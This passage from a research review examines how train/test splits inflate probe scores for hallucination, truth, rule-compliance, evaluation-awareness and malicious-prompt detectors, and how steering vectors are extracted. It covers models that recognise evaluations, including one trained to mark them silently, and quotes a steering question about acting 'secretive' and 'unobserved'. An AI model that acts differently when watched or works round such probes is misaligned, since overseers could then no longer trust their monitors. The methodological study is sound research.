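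Measuring within-question AUROC under the random split as well would help explain that gain. The within-question AUROC will rise if the detector has memorised particular answers, but not if it has only learned how often the model gets a familiar question wrong, since that raises or lowers the scores of all answers to the question together. Memorisation is plausible here because all ten answers come from one search for likely continuations, and such answers often differ by only a few words.

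Even when questions are held out, a probe can also use cues in the wording of the answers. In a further analysis with Qwen, Sharma and colleagues trained logistic regression on one layer at a time and kept each question in a single fold. On TruthfulQA, the best layers reached an AUROC of 0.879, but the embedding layer alone reached 0.823. The embedding layer represents each token before the model has processed its context, so a classifier trained on it has little information beyond which words the answer contains. The difference was larger on TyDiQA-GP, where the best layers reached 0.890 and the embedding layer reached 0.773.

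### Two detectors under the same pair of splits

How much a detector benefits from being tested on people who also appear in its training data can depend heavily on its input. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies questions in which a language model has to choose between two people who share some attributes. In one example, the correct answer is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. The model chose Eric Clapton over Rod Stewart, even though the second clue rules Clapton out. The dataset ScientistQA contains such questions about scientists, often several about the same person.

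Tong and colleagues compared two detectors that predict whether the model's choice between two candidates is correct. The perturbation detector finds the two-word phrase that most affects the model's preference, deletes it, and measures the effects of the remaining phrases. Of its 127 features, 47 describe how the candidates' scores change, and the other 80 are compressed from the model's hidden states. A strongly regularised logistic regression combines them. The other detector is a small neural network that takes hidden states from a middle layer directly as input.

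The table compares a split grouped by person with a random split. "Known facts" refers to questions for which a separate test showed that the model knew the relevant facts. The Llama known-facts set has 1,077 questions in 335 person groups, about three per person.

| Model and questions | Perturbation, grouped | Perturbation, random | Network, grouped | Network, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, known facts | 0.908 | 0.917 | 0.765 | 0.904 |
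| Llama, all | 0.794 | 0.819 | 0.626 | 0.808 |
| Mistral, known facts | 0.824 | 0.846 | 0.681 | 0.867 |
| Mistral, all | 0.739 | 0.789 | 0.585 | 0.788 |
| Qwen, known facts | 0.861 | 0.887 | 0.713 | 0.863 |
| Qwen, all | 0.720 | 0.768 | 0.565 | 0.783 |

The perturbation detector scored 0.9 to 5.0 points higher on the random split than on the grouped split, and the network scored 13.9 to 21.8 points higher. For Mistral on known facts, the network was 2 points ahead of the detector on the random split but 14 points behind it on the grouped split.

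These figures need some caution because the paper's text and table disagree. For the network on Llama's known facts, the text gives a grouped score of 0.730, while the table gives 0.765. The text also says the comparison was not completed for Mistral and Qwen, although the table lists results for both. The Llama rows are therefore the better evidence, and the network's gain there is at least 13.9 points with either score.

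Tong and colleagues point out that the grouped and random scores also come from different test protocols. The grouped scores come from five-fold cross-validation, which tests every question once, repeated with three random seeds. The random scores come from single test sets with 20% of the questions, averaged over six draws for the perturbation detector. Cross-validation can give a lower AUROC if it ranks questions from all five folds together, because the five separately trained classifiers may produce scores on different scales. Part of the gap between the two columns may therefore come from the scoring method.

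This effect is probably small for the perturbation detector, whose scores differ by only 0.9 points on Llama's known facts. It could be larger for the network, whose scores may vary more between training runs. Running the random split with the same five-fold procedure would show how large the effect is.

There is also some indirect evidence that the grouped score is more realistic for the network. Tong and colleagues trained both detectors on ScientistQA and applied them unchanged to questions of the same form about athletes, musicians and buildings. With Llama, the network scored 0.753, close to its grouped score and far below the 0.904 from the random split. The perturbation detector scored 0.931, higher than either of its scores on ScientistQA. The new questions may be easier for it, since the two sets differ in their share of correct answers as well as their subjects.

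The reason the network gains so much more is less certain. Tong and colleagues suggest that a probe on hidden states can exploit regularities specific to a person. Hidden states presumably encode who the question is about, so the network could learn that the model usually gets questions about a certain chemist wrong. The perturbation features mostly describe how removing a phrase affects the model, which should reveal less about the person. But the perturbation detector also uses hidden states, in compressed form, and its classifier is simpler and more strongly regularised. The two methods differ in input, classifier and regularisation, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

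### When the two scores agree

Two other studies found almost no difference, but neither is good evidence that shared groups are harmless. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave language models multi-step arithmetic problems and sometimes replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. A linear probe had to detect from the activations whether the text contained such an error. Each problem appeared in three versions: one clean, one with the error, and one with both the error and a question asking the model how confident it was.

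Goel and colleagues compared ordinary five-fold cross-validation with cross-validation that kept all versions of a problem in the same fold. They used the same layer and the same way of combining token positions for both.

| Model | Random folds | Folds grouped by problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.991 | 0.994 |
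| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 0.991 | 0.994 |

The scores differ by at most 0.003, and the grouped score is higher in four of the five rows. Goel and colleagues say that the grouped folds share no template between training and test, and conclude that the probe has not memorised problems or templates.

The claim about templates is almost certainly wrong. 12 template functions generated all 500 problems in the dataset by filling in different numbers. The folds keep each problem's prompts together but can separate problems from the same template. Each model processed 258 prompts, three per problem, which gives 86 problems, or about seven per template. If the problems are assigned to five folds at random, the chance that all seven from one template land in the same fold is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. Nearly every test problem therefore shares its template with training problems, so the result supports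 a claim about new numbers in familiar templates.

Goel and colleagues also trained a probe on four types of error and tested it on a fifth. The five types included adding 1 to the right value, multiplying it by 10 and giving the wrong unit. The probe detected the held-out type with an AUROC above 0.91 for every model and type. This is better evidence that the probe does not just recognise one kind of wrong number, although the test still used templates from training. But the same probe was close to chance at predicting whether an error would make the model's final answer wrong, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53.

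In the other study, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) audited detectors that check whether a described action breaks a written rule. Each case in the dataset consists of a rule and a scenario, and the cases cover 20 domains, including European data protection law and the content policies of several companies. In each domain, they used 40% of the cases to fit a mean-difference probe to the final-token activations of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

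Of the test cases, 68% were based on a rule that also appeared in training. Sadhu and colleagues removed these cases and scored the same probes on the rest. In the 19 domains where this was possible, the average AUROC was 0.962, compared with 0.956 on the full test sets.

Unlike a grouped split, this design leaves the training data unchanged, so it has the advantage that both scores describe the same probe. However, the remaining test cases may be easier or harder than those removed, as with the new purchase descriptions in Gupta's study. Many of the remaining test sets were also small. Eight domains had 30 or fewer cases left, and all eight scored exactly 1, which helped raise the average.

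AUROC fell from 0.909 to 0.731 in the foundational rights domain, where only 31 of the 200 test cases were left (18 violations and 13 compliant cases). With so few cases, a standard approximation puts the standard error of the score at about 0.09, so the drop is roughly two standard errors. It could well be chance, since this was the worst of 19 results. Sadhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the small sample combined with a signal that was already fairly weak in this domain.

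Shared rules likely made so little difference because the probe doesn't use the rule, and so can't benefit from having seen it in training. The researchers tested this by deleting the rule from every case and refitting the probe. The average AUROC over the 20 domains was 0.955 without the rule and 0.952 with it. Shuffling the words of the rule or substituting one from another domain gave nearly the same result. With the rule alone and no scenario, the probe reached only 0.563.

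The close agreement between 0.962 and 0.956 is therefore compatible with a probe that does not detect rule violations. Whether a scenario breaks a rule depends on the rule, but this probe seems to detect whether the scenario has the tone of a violation. A direction fitted to the sentiment of film reviews averaged 0.914 on the same cases, and a bag-of-words classifier 0.896. Scenarios written for many different rules share this tone, so testing on held-out rules does not reveal the problem.

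To remove the cue, Sadhu and colleagues wrote 200 sets of two rules and two scenarios, in which each rule and scenario appears in one violation and one compliant case. In one set, the first rule lets a bank apply simplified checks to dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000, and the second rule swaps the two limits. The scenarios describe a retail account and an institutional account, each holding $2,500. The original probe scored 0.501 on these cases. Probes fitted to the new cases did little better, and the best, a small neural network on the larger model Qwen3-8B, scored 0.670. A language model that reasoned step by step scored 0.849 on a sample of the cases, so the task can be solved.

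### Why the gaps differ

The studies differ in several ways at once. The table sets out the main ones, with one result from each study or detector.

| Probe and data | Group | Prompts per group | Labels within a group | AUROC on new groups | AUROC with familiar groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP, Qwen, NQ-Open | Question | 10 | Vary with the model's answers | 0.677 | 0.810 |
| Network, Llama, ScientistQA (known facts) | Person | About 3 | Vary with the model's answers | 0.765 | 0.904 |
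| Perturbation, Llama, ScientistQA (known facts) | Person | About 3 | Vary with the model's answers | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe, Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | Problem | 3 | One clean, two with an error | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Mean difference, Llama-3.2-1B, compliance | Rule | Varies | Balanced within each domain | 0.962 | 0.956 (full test) |

Label balance fits the pattern best. Recognising a group helps a probe only if the group's training prompts help predict the label of the test prompt. In the data from Sharma and colleagues and from Tong and colleagues, the labels depend on whether the model answered correctly, and a model can be right much more often about one question or person than another. In the arithmetic data, every problem has the same mix of labels, so recognising the problem does not help and could even lower the score, as it did with the NQ-Swap pairs.

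This explanation is still a conjecture, because none of the comparisons changes only the balance of labels. One could test it on ScientistQA by scoring each test question by the share of correct answers to training questions about the same person. A high AUROC would show that recognising the person is enough to produce much of the gap. Li and colleagues ran a similar check by training a classifier on the identifiers alone.

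Group size explains much less. With ten answers per question and 75% of them in training, a test answer shares its question with almost seven training answers on average. ScientistQA has only about three questions per person, yet the network gained more from the random split than any detector did in Sharma and colleagues' experiments. The arithmetic problems also come in groups of three, but the split made no difference for them.

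The evidence on probe capacity is mixed. ACT-ViT is a transformer, but it gained less from familiar questions than HARP's two-layer network or the random forest in LOTUS. It uses 30% dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and can reduce memorisation. Sharma and colleagues also ran ACT-ViT on Qwen with 100 token positions instead of 20. This is closer to a controlled test because the classifier stays the same. The gain from the random split rose from 4.0 to 5.9 points on TyDiQA-GP and from 2.2 to 2.5 on TruthfulQA. These increases are too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

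Near-perfect scores limit what a comparison between random and grouped splits can detect. In the arithmetic experiment, the grouped scores range from 0.992 to 0.998, so a random split could not have raised any of them by more than 0.008. Finding no gap would be more informative on a task where the probe scores around 0.8.

However, the ceiling doesn't fully explain the differences between Sharma and colleagues' datasets. With Qwen, the random split closed 59% of the gap between HARP's grouped score and a perfect score on TyDiQA-GP, but only 33% on TriviaQA. This percentage was larger on TyDiQA-GP for all three detectors and both language models.

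The number of training questions may be part of the reason, since TyDiQA-GP has 440 questions and TriviaQA has 9,960. In the margin model, each group's peculiarities affect the probe less when there are more groups. This is consistent with a result for Qwen on TruthfulQA, where LOTUS scored 0.771 on new questions after training on 5% of the training questions and 0.878 after training on all of them. But any classifier tends to improve with more data, and TyDiQA-GP and TriviaQA also differ in other ways, such as the passage that accompanies each TyDiQA-GP question. Repeating the reduced training runs under the random split would show whether the gap between random-split and new-question scores shrinks as the number of questions grows.

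## Testing probes on new templates, formats and datasets

A probe with a near-perfect score on new prompts from familiar templates may rank prompts in a new format no better than chance, or even in reverse order. Such a low score is compatible with two explanations. The training prompts may be flawed, so that the probe learned a cue, such as a multiple-choice layout, that correlates with the label only in the training template. Or the probe may have learned the intended concept, but the model represents that concept along a different direction in the new context.

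### Truth probes with and without an instruction

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) changed only the prompt around each statement. The bare template is the statement alone, such as "The city of Paris is in France." The instructed template puts "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. The researchers trained a linear probe on the last token's activation at every layer. They studied four models, and the results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

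The statements belong to three groups of tasks. Retrieval statements are claims that a city is in a country, negations of such claims, or two such claims joined with "and". Counting statements give the number of cities in a list that are in a given country. Arithmetic statements are equations with one to three operations.

Poulis and colleagues compared the bare and instructed probes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. They also tested the bare probe on activations from the instructed template.

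| Tasks | Similarity of bare and instructed probes | Bare probe on instructed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Almost perpendicular | AUROC drops sharply at certain layers for plain and negated statements |
| Counting | Low in early and middle layers, higher in the last ones | AUROC is consistently much lower |
| Arithmetic | Low in early and middle layers, higher in the last ones | AUROC is lower but does not collapse |

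Probes from different templates with instructions were closely aligned, even though one template asked for "TRUE or FALSE" and another asked whether the model could evaluate the statement. Rewording the instruction therefore changed the probes much less than adding an instruction did.

The control experiments make it less clear that the instruction caused the change. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made almost no difference. Dropping "Answer" while keeping the question brought the direction back close to the one for the bare statement. A nonsense prefix ("Green table running bright.") combined with "Answer:" also gave a direction unlike the bare one, though the shift was smaller than with a question about truth. Part of the change may therefore come from reading the activation after "Answer" rather than at the end of the statement. Testing the statement with "Answer:" but no prefix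 would show how large that part is. For the city prompts, a template that adds words after the statement may be a harder test than a paraphrase.

A low cosine similarity also does not show that a probe will fail. Suppose the mean activations of true and false statements are a distance D apart, with independent normal noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. If a probe's direction has cosine similarity c with the line between the means, its AUROC is

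Φ(cD/√2).

With D = 20, a probe with c = 0.1 reaches 0.92. With D = 2, a probe with c = 0.5 reaches only 0.76, and the best direction can't exceed 0.92. This may be why the scores of the almost perpendicular retrieval probes dropped sharply only at certain layers. Researchers should therefore report the transferred score as well as the similarity.

The choice of layer matters just as much. A probe trained on plain city statements was nearly perfect on held-out plain statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning it ranked almost every pair backwards. It worked on both kinds of statement in the middle layers.

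Poulis and colleagues explain this with two directions. A general direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not", and a second direction reverses when "not" appears. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and the general one for about 0.1. At layer 12 each accounted for about 0.33, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more. The reversing direction behaves like the exclusive-or directions described earlier. Early layers may represent the association between Paris and France before the model has processed "not". A researcher who chose a layer using only statements without "not" would have no reason to avoid layers 4 to 10.

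### When a truth direction counts as shared

Two research groups seem to disagree about whether truth directions carry over to new contexts, but they asked different questions and set different standards for success. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, concluded that the directions mostly don't carry over. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that they do in more capable models.

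Azizian and colleagues had language models answer questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Another language model judged each answer, and the researchers trained a linear probe for each dataset to predict from the activations whether the answer was correct. In the main experiment, with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The probes for two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and NQ, had a similarity above 0.7 and worked well on each other's data. The biology and mathematics probes transferred poorly.

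Bao and colleagues used statements written by researchers. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negations of the same statements. They counted the transfer as successful if a probe's average AUROC on a topic was above 0.5.

| Models | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 of 6 |
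| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned version | 6 of 6 |

Azizian and colleagues compared each transferred probe with one trained on the test task itself. If the transferred probe scored 0.65 and the task's own probe scored 0.85, they would count that as a large loss, while Bao and colleagues would count it as a success. The contexts also differ more in Azizian and colleagues' study, where topic, question format and type of reasoning can all change together. In Bao and colleagues' study, the facts stay the same and the main change is the word "not".

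A threshold of 0.5 makes the intermediate results hard to interpret. If each topic were equally likely to score above or below 0.5, four or more of the six would pass 34% of the time. The chance that none would pass is 1 in 64, as is the chance that all six would. The complete failure of Llama-2-7B therefore suggests that the probes ranked statements in reverse, not just that they had no signal. Shared facts could contribute to this reversal, as they did with the NQ-Swap pairs, because every negated test statement has an affirmative counterpart in training with the opposite label.

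Bao and colleagues also tested each model at a single layer, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the variation within each class. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the general and reversing directions equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. Probes at a later layer might have passed on more topics. The differences between models may therefore partly reflect how far each had processed "not" by the chosen layer.

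The word "orthogonal" in the other study's title needs some care too. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, while random directions in 3,584 dimensions, the size of these activations, typically have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero. Estimation error also pushes the similarity down. If two probes trained on separate samples of task 1 have similarity r₁, and the corresponding value for task 2 is r₂, then the similarity of the underlying directions is roughly

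measured similarity / √(r₁r₂),

provided the errors in different probes are unrelated. With r₁ = r₂ = 0.5, a measured similarity of 0.4 between tasks would imply an underlying similarity of 0.8. Training two probes per task is cheap, and it gives the baseline needed to interpret such numbers.

For each task, Azizian and colleagues also combined the six probes for the other tasks, using the best weights. The combined probe did worse than the task's own probe. This is good evidence against a fully shared direction but does not rule out a partly shared one. In the margin model, for instance, combining probes from other contexts would recover the common direction but miss the new context's own deviation.

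### Evidence that separates the two readings

A useful first step is to train a probe on the new context. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about two-city lists, and it had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists. A probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained usable information about truth that the first probe missed. If the new probe had also failed, the model might not have represented the answer, or might have represented it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

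Success in the new context still doesn't say why the first probe failed. Four further tests can help:

| Test | Result if the probe learned a cue | Result if the representation differs by context |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or balance the suspected cue in the original context | The probe's score falls there too | The probe still works there |
| Classify the original prompts from their words alone | This may work as well as the probe | This need not work |
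| Train one probe on several contexts with the cue balanced, then test it on another context | The probe works in the new context | No single direction works, although each context has a good probe of its own |
| Change activations along the probe's direction | The model's answers change little, or for unrelated reasons | Answers change as expected in the original context but less in others |

The third test has to use a context the probe wasn't trained on. A linear probe with thousands of coordinates can add together separate directions for separate contexts, so success on its training contexts doesn't show that the contexts share a single direction.

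Both readings can be partly right, because a probe can combine a shared truth direction, a direction specific to one context and a formatting cue. The tests measure how much of the probe's score depends on each.

When Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, the probes' AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, depending on the type of probe. The probes therefore relied on something the model had learned. But training also makes formats and word associations easier for probes to read, so this control does not show that the probes relied on truth.

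### Evaluation awareness and benchmark format

Research on evaluation awareness shows how hard it is to separate a concept from its usual format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* independently varied whether a prompt came from an evaluation or ordinary use and whether it had a benchmark or casual format. The paper's standard probe, described earlier, mostly detected benchmark format.

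The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and casual user prompts, with 1,076 of each and similar lengths. The paired probe was trained on all four combinations. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe labelled "evaluation" at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Prompts | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | Three benchmarks | 98.8% | 98.5% |
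| Evaluation, casual format | First lines of dialogues from MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, casual format | User prompts from ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark format | ShareGPT prompts rewritten by a language model | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's results support the first reading. Rewriting prompts can also introduce new cues. Some rewritten questions at first included an answer, and the standard probe labelled only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. Without the answers, it labelled 94–95% as evaluation.

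The paired probe could have succeeded by detecting each prompt's source, which makes the result less conclusive. Format no longer predicts the label, but source still does, because every ordinary prompt comes from ShareGPT and every casual evaluation prompt comes from MuTual. The test used a random 80/20 split, so the probe was trained on other prompts from the same sources. It could even have been trained on a ShareGPT prompt and tested on the rewritten version, which has the same label. The first line of a MuTual dialogue may also contain little sign of an evaluation beyond the style of that dataset.

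The paired probe labelled none of 920 prompts from two new datasets, the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, as evaluation. It may have learned to recognise capability tests, which made up the benchmark part of its training data, or it may have learned to recognise particular sources. Testing it on a new set of casual capability questions would help distinguish between these explanations.

Another approach is to train on prompts that differ only in the stated context. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) fitted a mean-difference probe to 16 matched pairs of prompts from earlier work. Each pair presents the same task once as a request from a real user and once as an evaluation. They tested the probe on 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and 100 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and repeated the test with ten samples.

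At the best layer, AUROC was above 0.7 in all six models tested, while random directions stayed close to 0.5. However, the best layer was selected by its test score, and the direction ranked prompts worse than chance at several layers, especially in the Olmo models. In Nemotron3-49B, the probe worked in the earliest layers but was near chance in later ones. Averaging over all tokens gave that model an AUROC of about 0.3 from the middle layers on, and the ordering calibrated on two other benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, reversed on MASK.

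Matching the training pairs keeps topic and style from shaping the direction, but the test prompts are not matched. MASK and WildChat differ in topic, style and length, and a direction could separate them using any of these features. One would expect a reversal between benchmarks if the direction overlaps with such features by accident. Random directions are a weak check for this, because differences between real prompts tend to lie along directions in which activations vary a lot. A stronger check would be to build directions from 16 matched pairs about something irrelevant, such as whether the user is a doctor or a lawyer, and test whether they also separate MASK from WildChat.

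Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer when it took a prompt for an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then labeled each prompt by whether the symbol appeared, rather than by the prompt's source. How often the model added the symbol depended strongly on context. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced the rate to below 1% on every benchmark in that comparison.

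They then tested probes built from the original model, before it learned to use the symbol. Four came from contrasting evaluation prompts with deployment prompts. One of these four, TH-16, is from the same earlier work as the 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used. Six others came from reasoning in which the model did or did not mention being tested. The table compares TH-16 with the best of these six, using activations from just before the reasoning begins.

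| Test prompts | TH-16 | Best probe trained on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 |

The four contrastive directions had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56. TH-16 was an exception on BBH, where it scored high because the prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this difference alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. At the start of the reasoning, TH-16 scored only 0.427 on BBH.

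Donnelly and colleagues may have got different results from Heidari and colleagues because they compared different sets of prompts. Heidari and colleagues rank prompts from one dataset against prompts from another, so recognising the dataset helps. Donnelly and colleagues rank prompts within a dataset, which removes that advantage unless the dataset contains several templates, as BBH does. The studies also used different models and labels, so this explanation still needs to be tested directly. A researcher could do this by scoring the same direction in the same model both between and within datasets.

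Probes from the original model may also fail because the extra training changed how the model represents evaluations. The score of 0.794 on WildChat shows that at least some information carried over. Adding TH-16 to the activations raised the rate of the symbol on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, while subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2%. A direction can therefore affect a behaviour on kinds of prompts where it predicts that behaviour poorly, so prediction and intervention need separate tests.

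### Leaving out whole datasets

Detectors of malicious prompts are usually trained on many datasets. Some contain harmful requests or hidden instructions meant to hijack a model, and others contain ordinary emails and questions. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 such datasets and trained linear probes on the activations of four models. Ordinary cross-validation puts prompts from every dataset in both the training and test folds, whereas leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trains the probe on all datasets but one and tests it on the one left out.

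| Model | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points. Fomin chose each model's layer by its accuracy on the left-out datasets, so a stricter procedure could produce somewhat larger gaps.

After Fomin merged two related sources, six of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a detector could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Scoring each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in its dataset would give an AUROC of about 0.97, calculated from the dataset sizes and malicious shares that Fomin reports. This is higher than any of the scores on left-out datasets, even though the method uses no information about a prompt except its source. The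 datasets are also easy to recognise, since a classifier trained to name each prompt's source from Llama's last-layer activations was right 89.1% of the time.

Single-class datasets don't fully explain the accuracy gap, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes. The gap varied widely between datasets. On jayavibhav, accuracy was 94.5% when the probe had trained on other prompts from that dataset and 69.1% when the dataset was left out of training. On safeguard, it was 97.9% and 96.7%. The two test samples for each dataset were not identical, so small differences mean little.

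Part of the AUROC gap may come from ranking scores from different probes together. AUROC can't be calculated for a dataset with only one class, so Fomin ranked the prompts from all the left-out datasets together, although separately trained probes had scored them. Differences in scale between the probes could lower the AUROC, as they could in Tong and colleagues' cross-validation.

Accuracy on a dataset with only one class can also mislead, because a shift in all the scores can move every prompt across the cut-off. InjecAgent contains only malicious prompts, and the probe detected 98.9% of them with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B. Testing each malicious dataset together with benign prompts in the same format would show whether the probe still ranks malicious prompts above benign ones.

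To see what the probes relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A probe trained on these features gives each one a weight. Fomin left out each dataset in turn, divided each feature's new weight by its original weight, and recorded the feature's lowest ratio. A lowest ratio near 1 means the feature kept its weight whichever dataset was left out. A low or negative ratio suggests that the feature's importance depended on one dataset.

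With a threshold of 0.5, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama probe (28%) depended on a dataset in this sense. The share fell to 14% with a threshold of 0.3 and rose to 56% with 0.7. The lowest of 18 ratios will also be small for some features by chance, especially if several features carry similar information. Leaving out random groups of prompts of the same sizes would show how often this happens.

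Removing the 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim they cause the gap. Seven other attempts to reduce it, including balancing the classes and giving some prompts more weight, changed performance on left-out datasets by −1.75 to +0.7 points.

The worst of these attempts removed the 16 directions that best identified the datasets. The effects ranged from a gain of 21.4 points on one malicious dataset to a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Fomin takes this as a sign that the directions for recognising datasets overlap with those for recognising malicious prompts. Some overlap is unavoidable, because any direction that separates malicious from benign prompts also separates the entirely malicious datasets from the entirely benign ones. The result therefore doesn't show whether the probes learned cues or the model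 represents different kinds of attack differently.

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) found a similar gap with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 in ordinary cross-validation. On left-out datasets, five types of probe, including three that used activations from the whole user message, had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.92. Accuracy fell from above 99% to between 77% and 81%. The two studies share an author and a company, so this is not an independent replication, but it shows that the gap also occurs in probes that read more than one token.

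### Training on more varied prompts

One remedy is to train probes on more templates, formats and datasets, so that no single cue predicts the label in all of them. Earlier work partly supports this. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which truth probes trained on one task did not generalise, but training on more than 40 datasets helped. Azizian and colleagues note that Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred better when trained on statements together with their negations.

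More variety in the training data did not solve the problem in the other experiments. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh task. The best Llama scores on new datasets were almost the same with Fomin's 18 datasets (0.912) as with the 29 used by David and colleagues (0.92), but the collections differ, so this is only weak evidence about the value of 11 more datasets. In the margin model, going from 17 to 28 training templates would improve accuracy on new templates by less than a percentage point.

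The type of variety probably matters more than the number of datasets. Another entirely malicious dataset gives the probe one more source to recognise, whereas benign prompts in the same format as the malicious ones make that format useless as a cue. Likewise, a few negated statements would have revealed the reversal that Poulis and colleagues found with "not", but more plain city statements would not have.

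A researcher can measure the benefit of more varied training data by drawing a fixed number of training prompts from increasing numbers of templates or datasets, always testing on the same left-out groups. If the score keeps rising and approaches that of a probe trained on the test context, the contexts share a usable direction that probes trained on fewer groups had missed. If the score levels off well below that, the model may represent the concept differently across contexts. Repeating the test with different training groups would show how much the result depends on which groups were included.

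If researchers know the contexts in which a probe will be used, they can include data from those contexts in training. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their tasks did only slightly worse on each task than a probe trained on that task alone. Adding up the weights of seven separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the data, which is consistent with the joint probe combining several directions. These results support a claim about those seven tasks, but not about other tasks.

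The opposite strategy is to make the contexts more alike. With bare statements, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three retrieval tasks, while one trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly. When Poulis and colleagues put the same question about correctness around every statement, the two probes averaged 1.0 and 0.96, respectively, across the instructed templates. The improvement appeared for different pairs of tasks in the Gemma models, and transfer to the harder counting tasks remained poor. A researcher who uses this method should include the instruction when applying the probe, because its score on instructed prompts is weak evidence of how well it works on statements without the instruction.

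## Testing steering vectors on prompts unlike those they came from

Researchers usually extract a steering vector from multiple-choice questions, then test whether it changes the model's behaviour as intended on more questions in the same format. Vectors that pass this test often still work when the instructions around the question change, but results are mixed when the model writes an open-ended answer. Even in the original format, steering can work on average but have the opposite effect on many prompts.

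### How contrastive activation addition extracts a vector

The most common method is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues applied to Llama 2. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, describe the steps:

1. Write a question with two answers, (A) and (B), one of which matches the behaviour. One question asks whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved". Answer (A) is "No" and (B) is "Yes", which matches the behaviour "believes it is not being watched by humans".
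2. Make two prompts from the question, one ending in the matching letter and one in the other letter.
3. Run the model on both and record the activation at the letter in a chosen layer.
4. Subtract the second activation from the first, and average the differences over all questions. The result is the vector v.
5. To steer, give the model a new question without an answer and add αv to the activation at the last token.

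The outcome is usually the logit difference, which is the logit of the matching letter minus the logit of the other letter.

The template can affect the vector in four ways. The two prompts in a pair end in different letters, so v can pick up the difference between "A" and "B". The multiple-choice layout may change how the model represents the behaviour. Some versions of the method add an instruction encouraging the behaviour to one prompt and an instruction discouraging it to the other, so v also reflects the wording of those instructions. Finally, step 3 records the activation after an answer has been given, but step 5 changes it before the model answers.

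### What cancels in the mean difference

Suppose an activation has only three coordinates. The first is 1 if the answer matches the behaviour and −1 if it doesn't. The second is 1 for the letter A and −1 for B. The third is 5 in every multiple-choice prompt.

| Question type | Prompt with matching answer | Prompt with other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching answer is (A) | (1, 1, 5) | (−1, −1, 5) | (2, 2, 0) |
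| Matching answer is (B) | (1, −1, 5) | (−1, 1, 5) | (2, −2, 0) |

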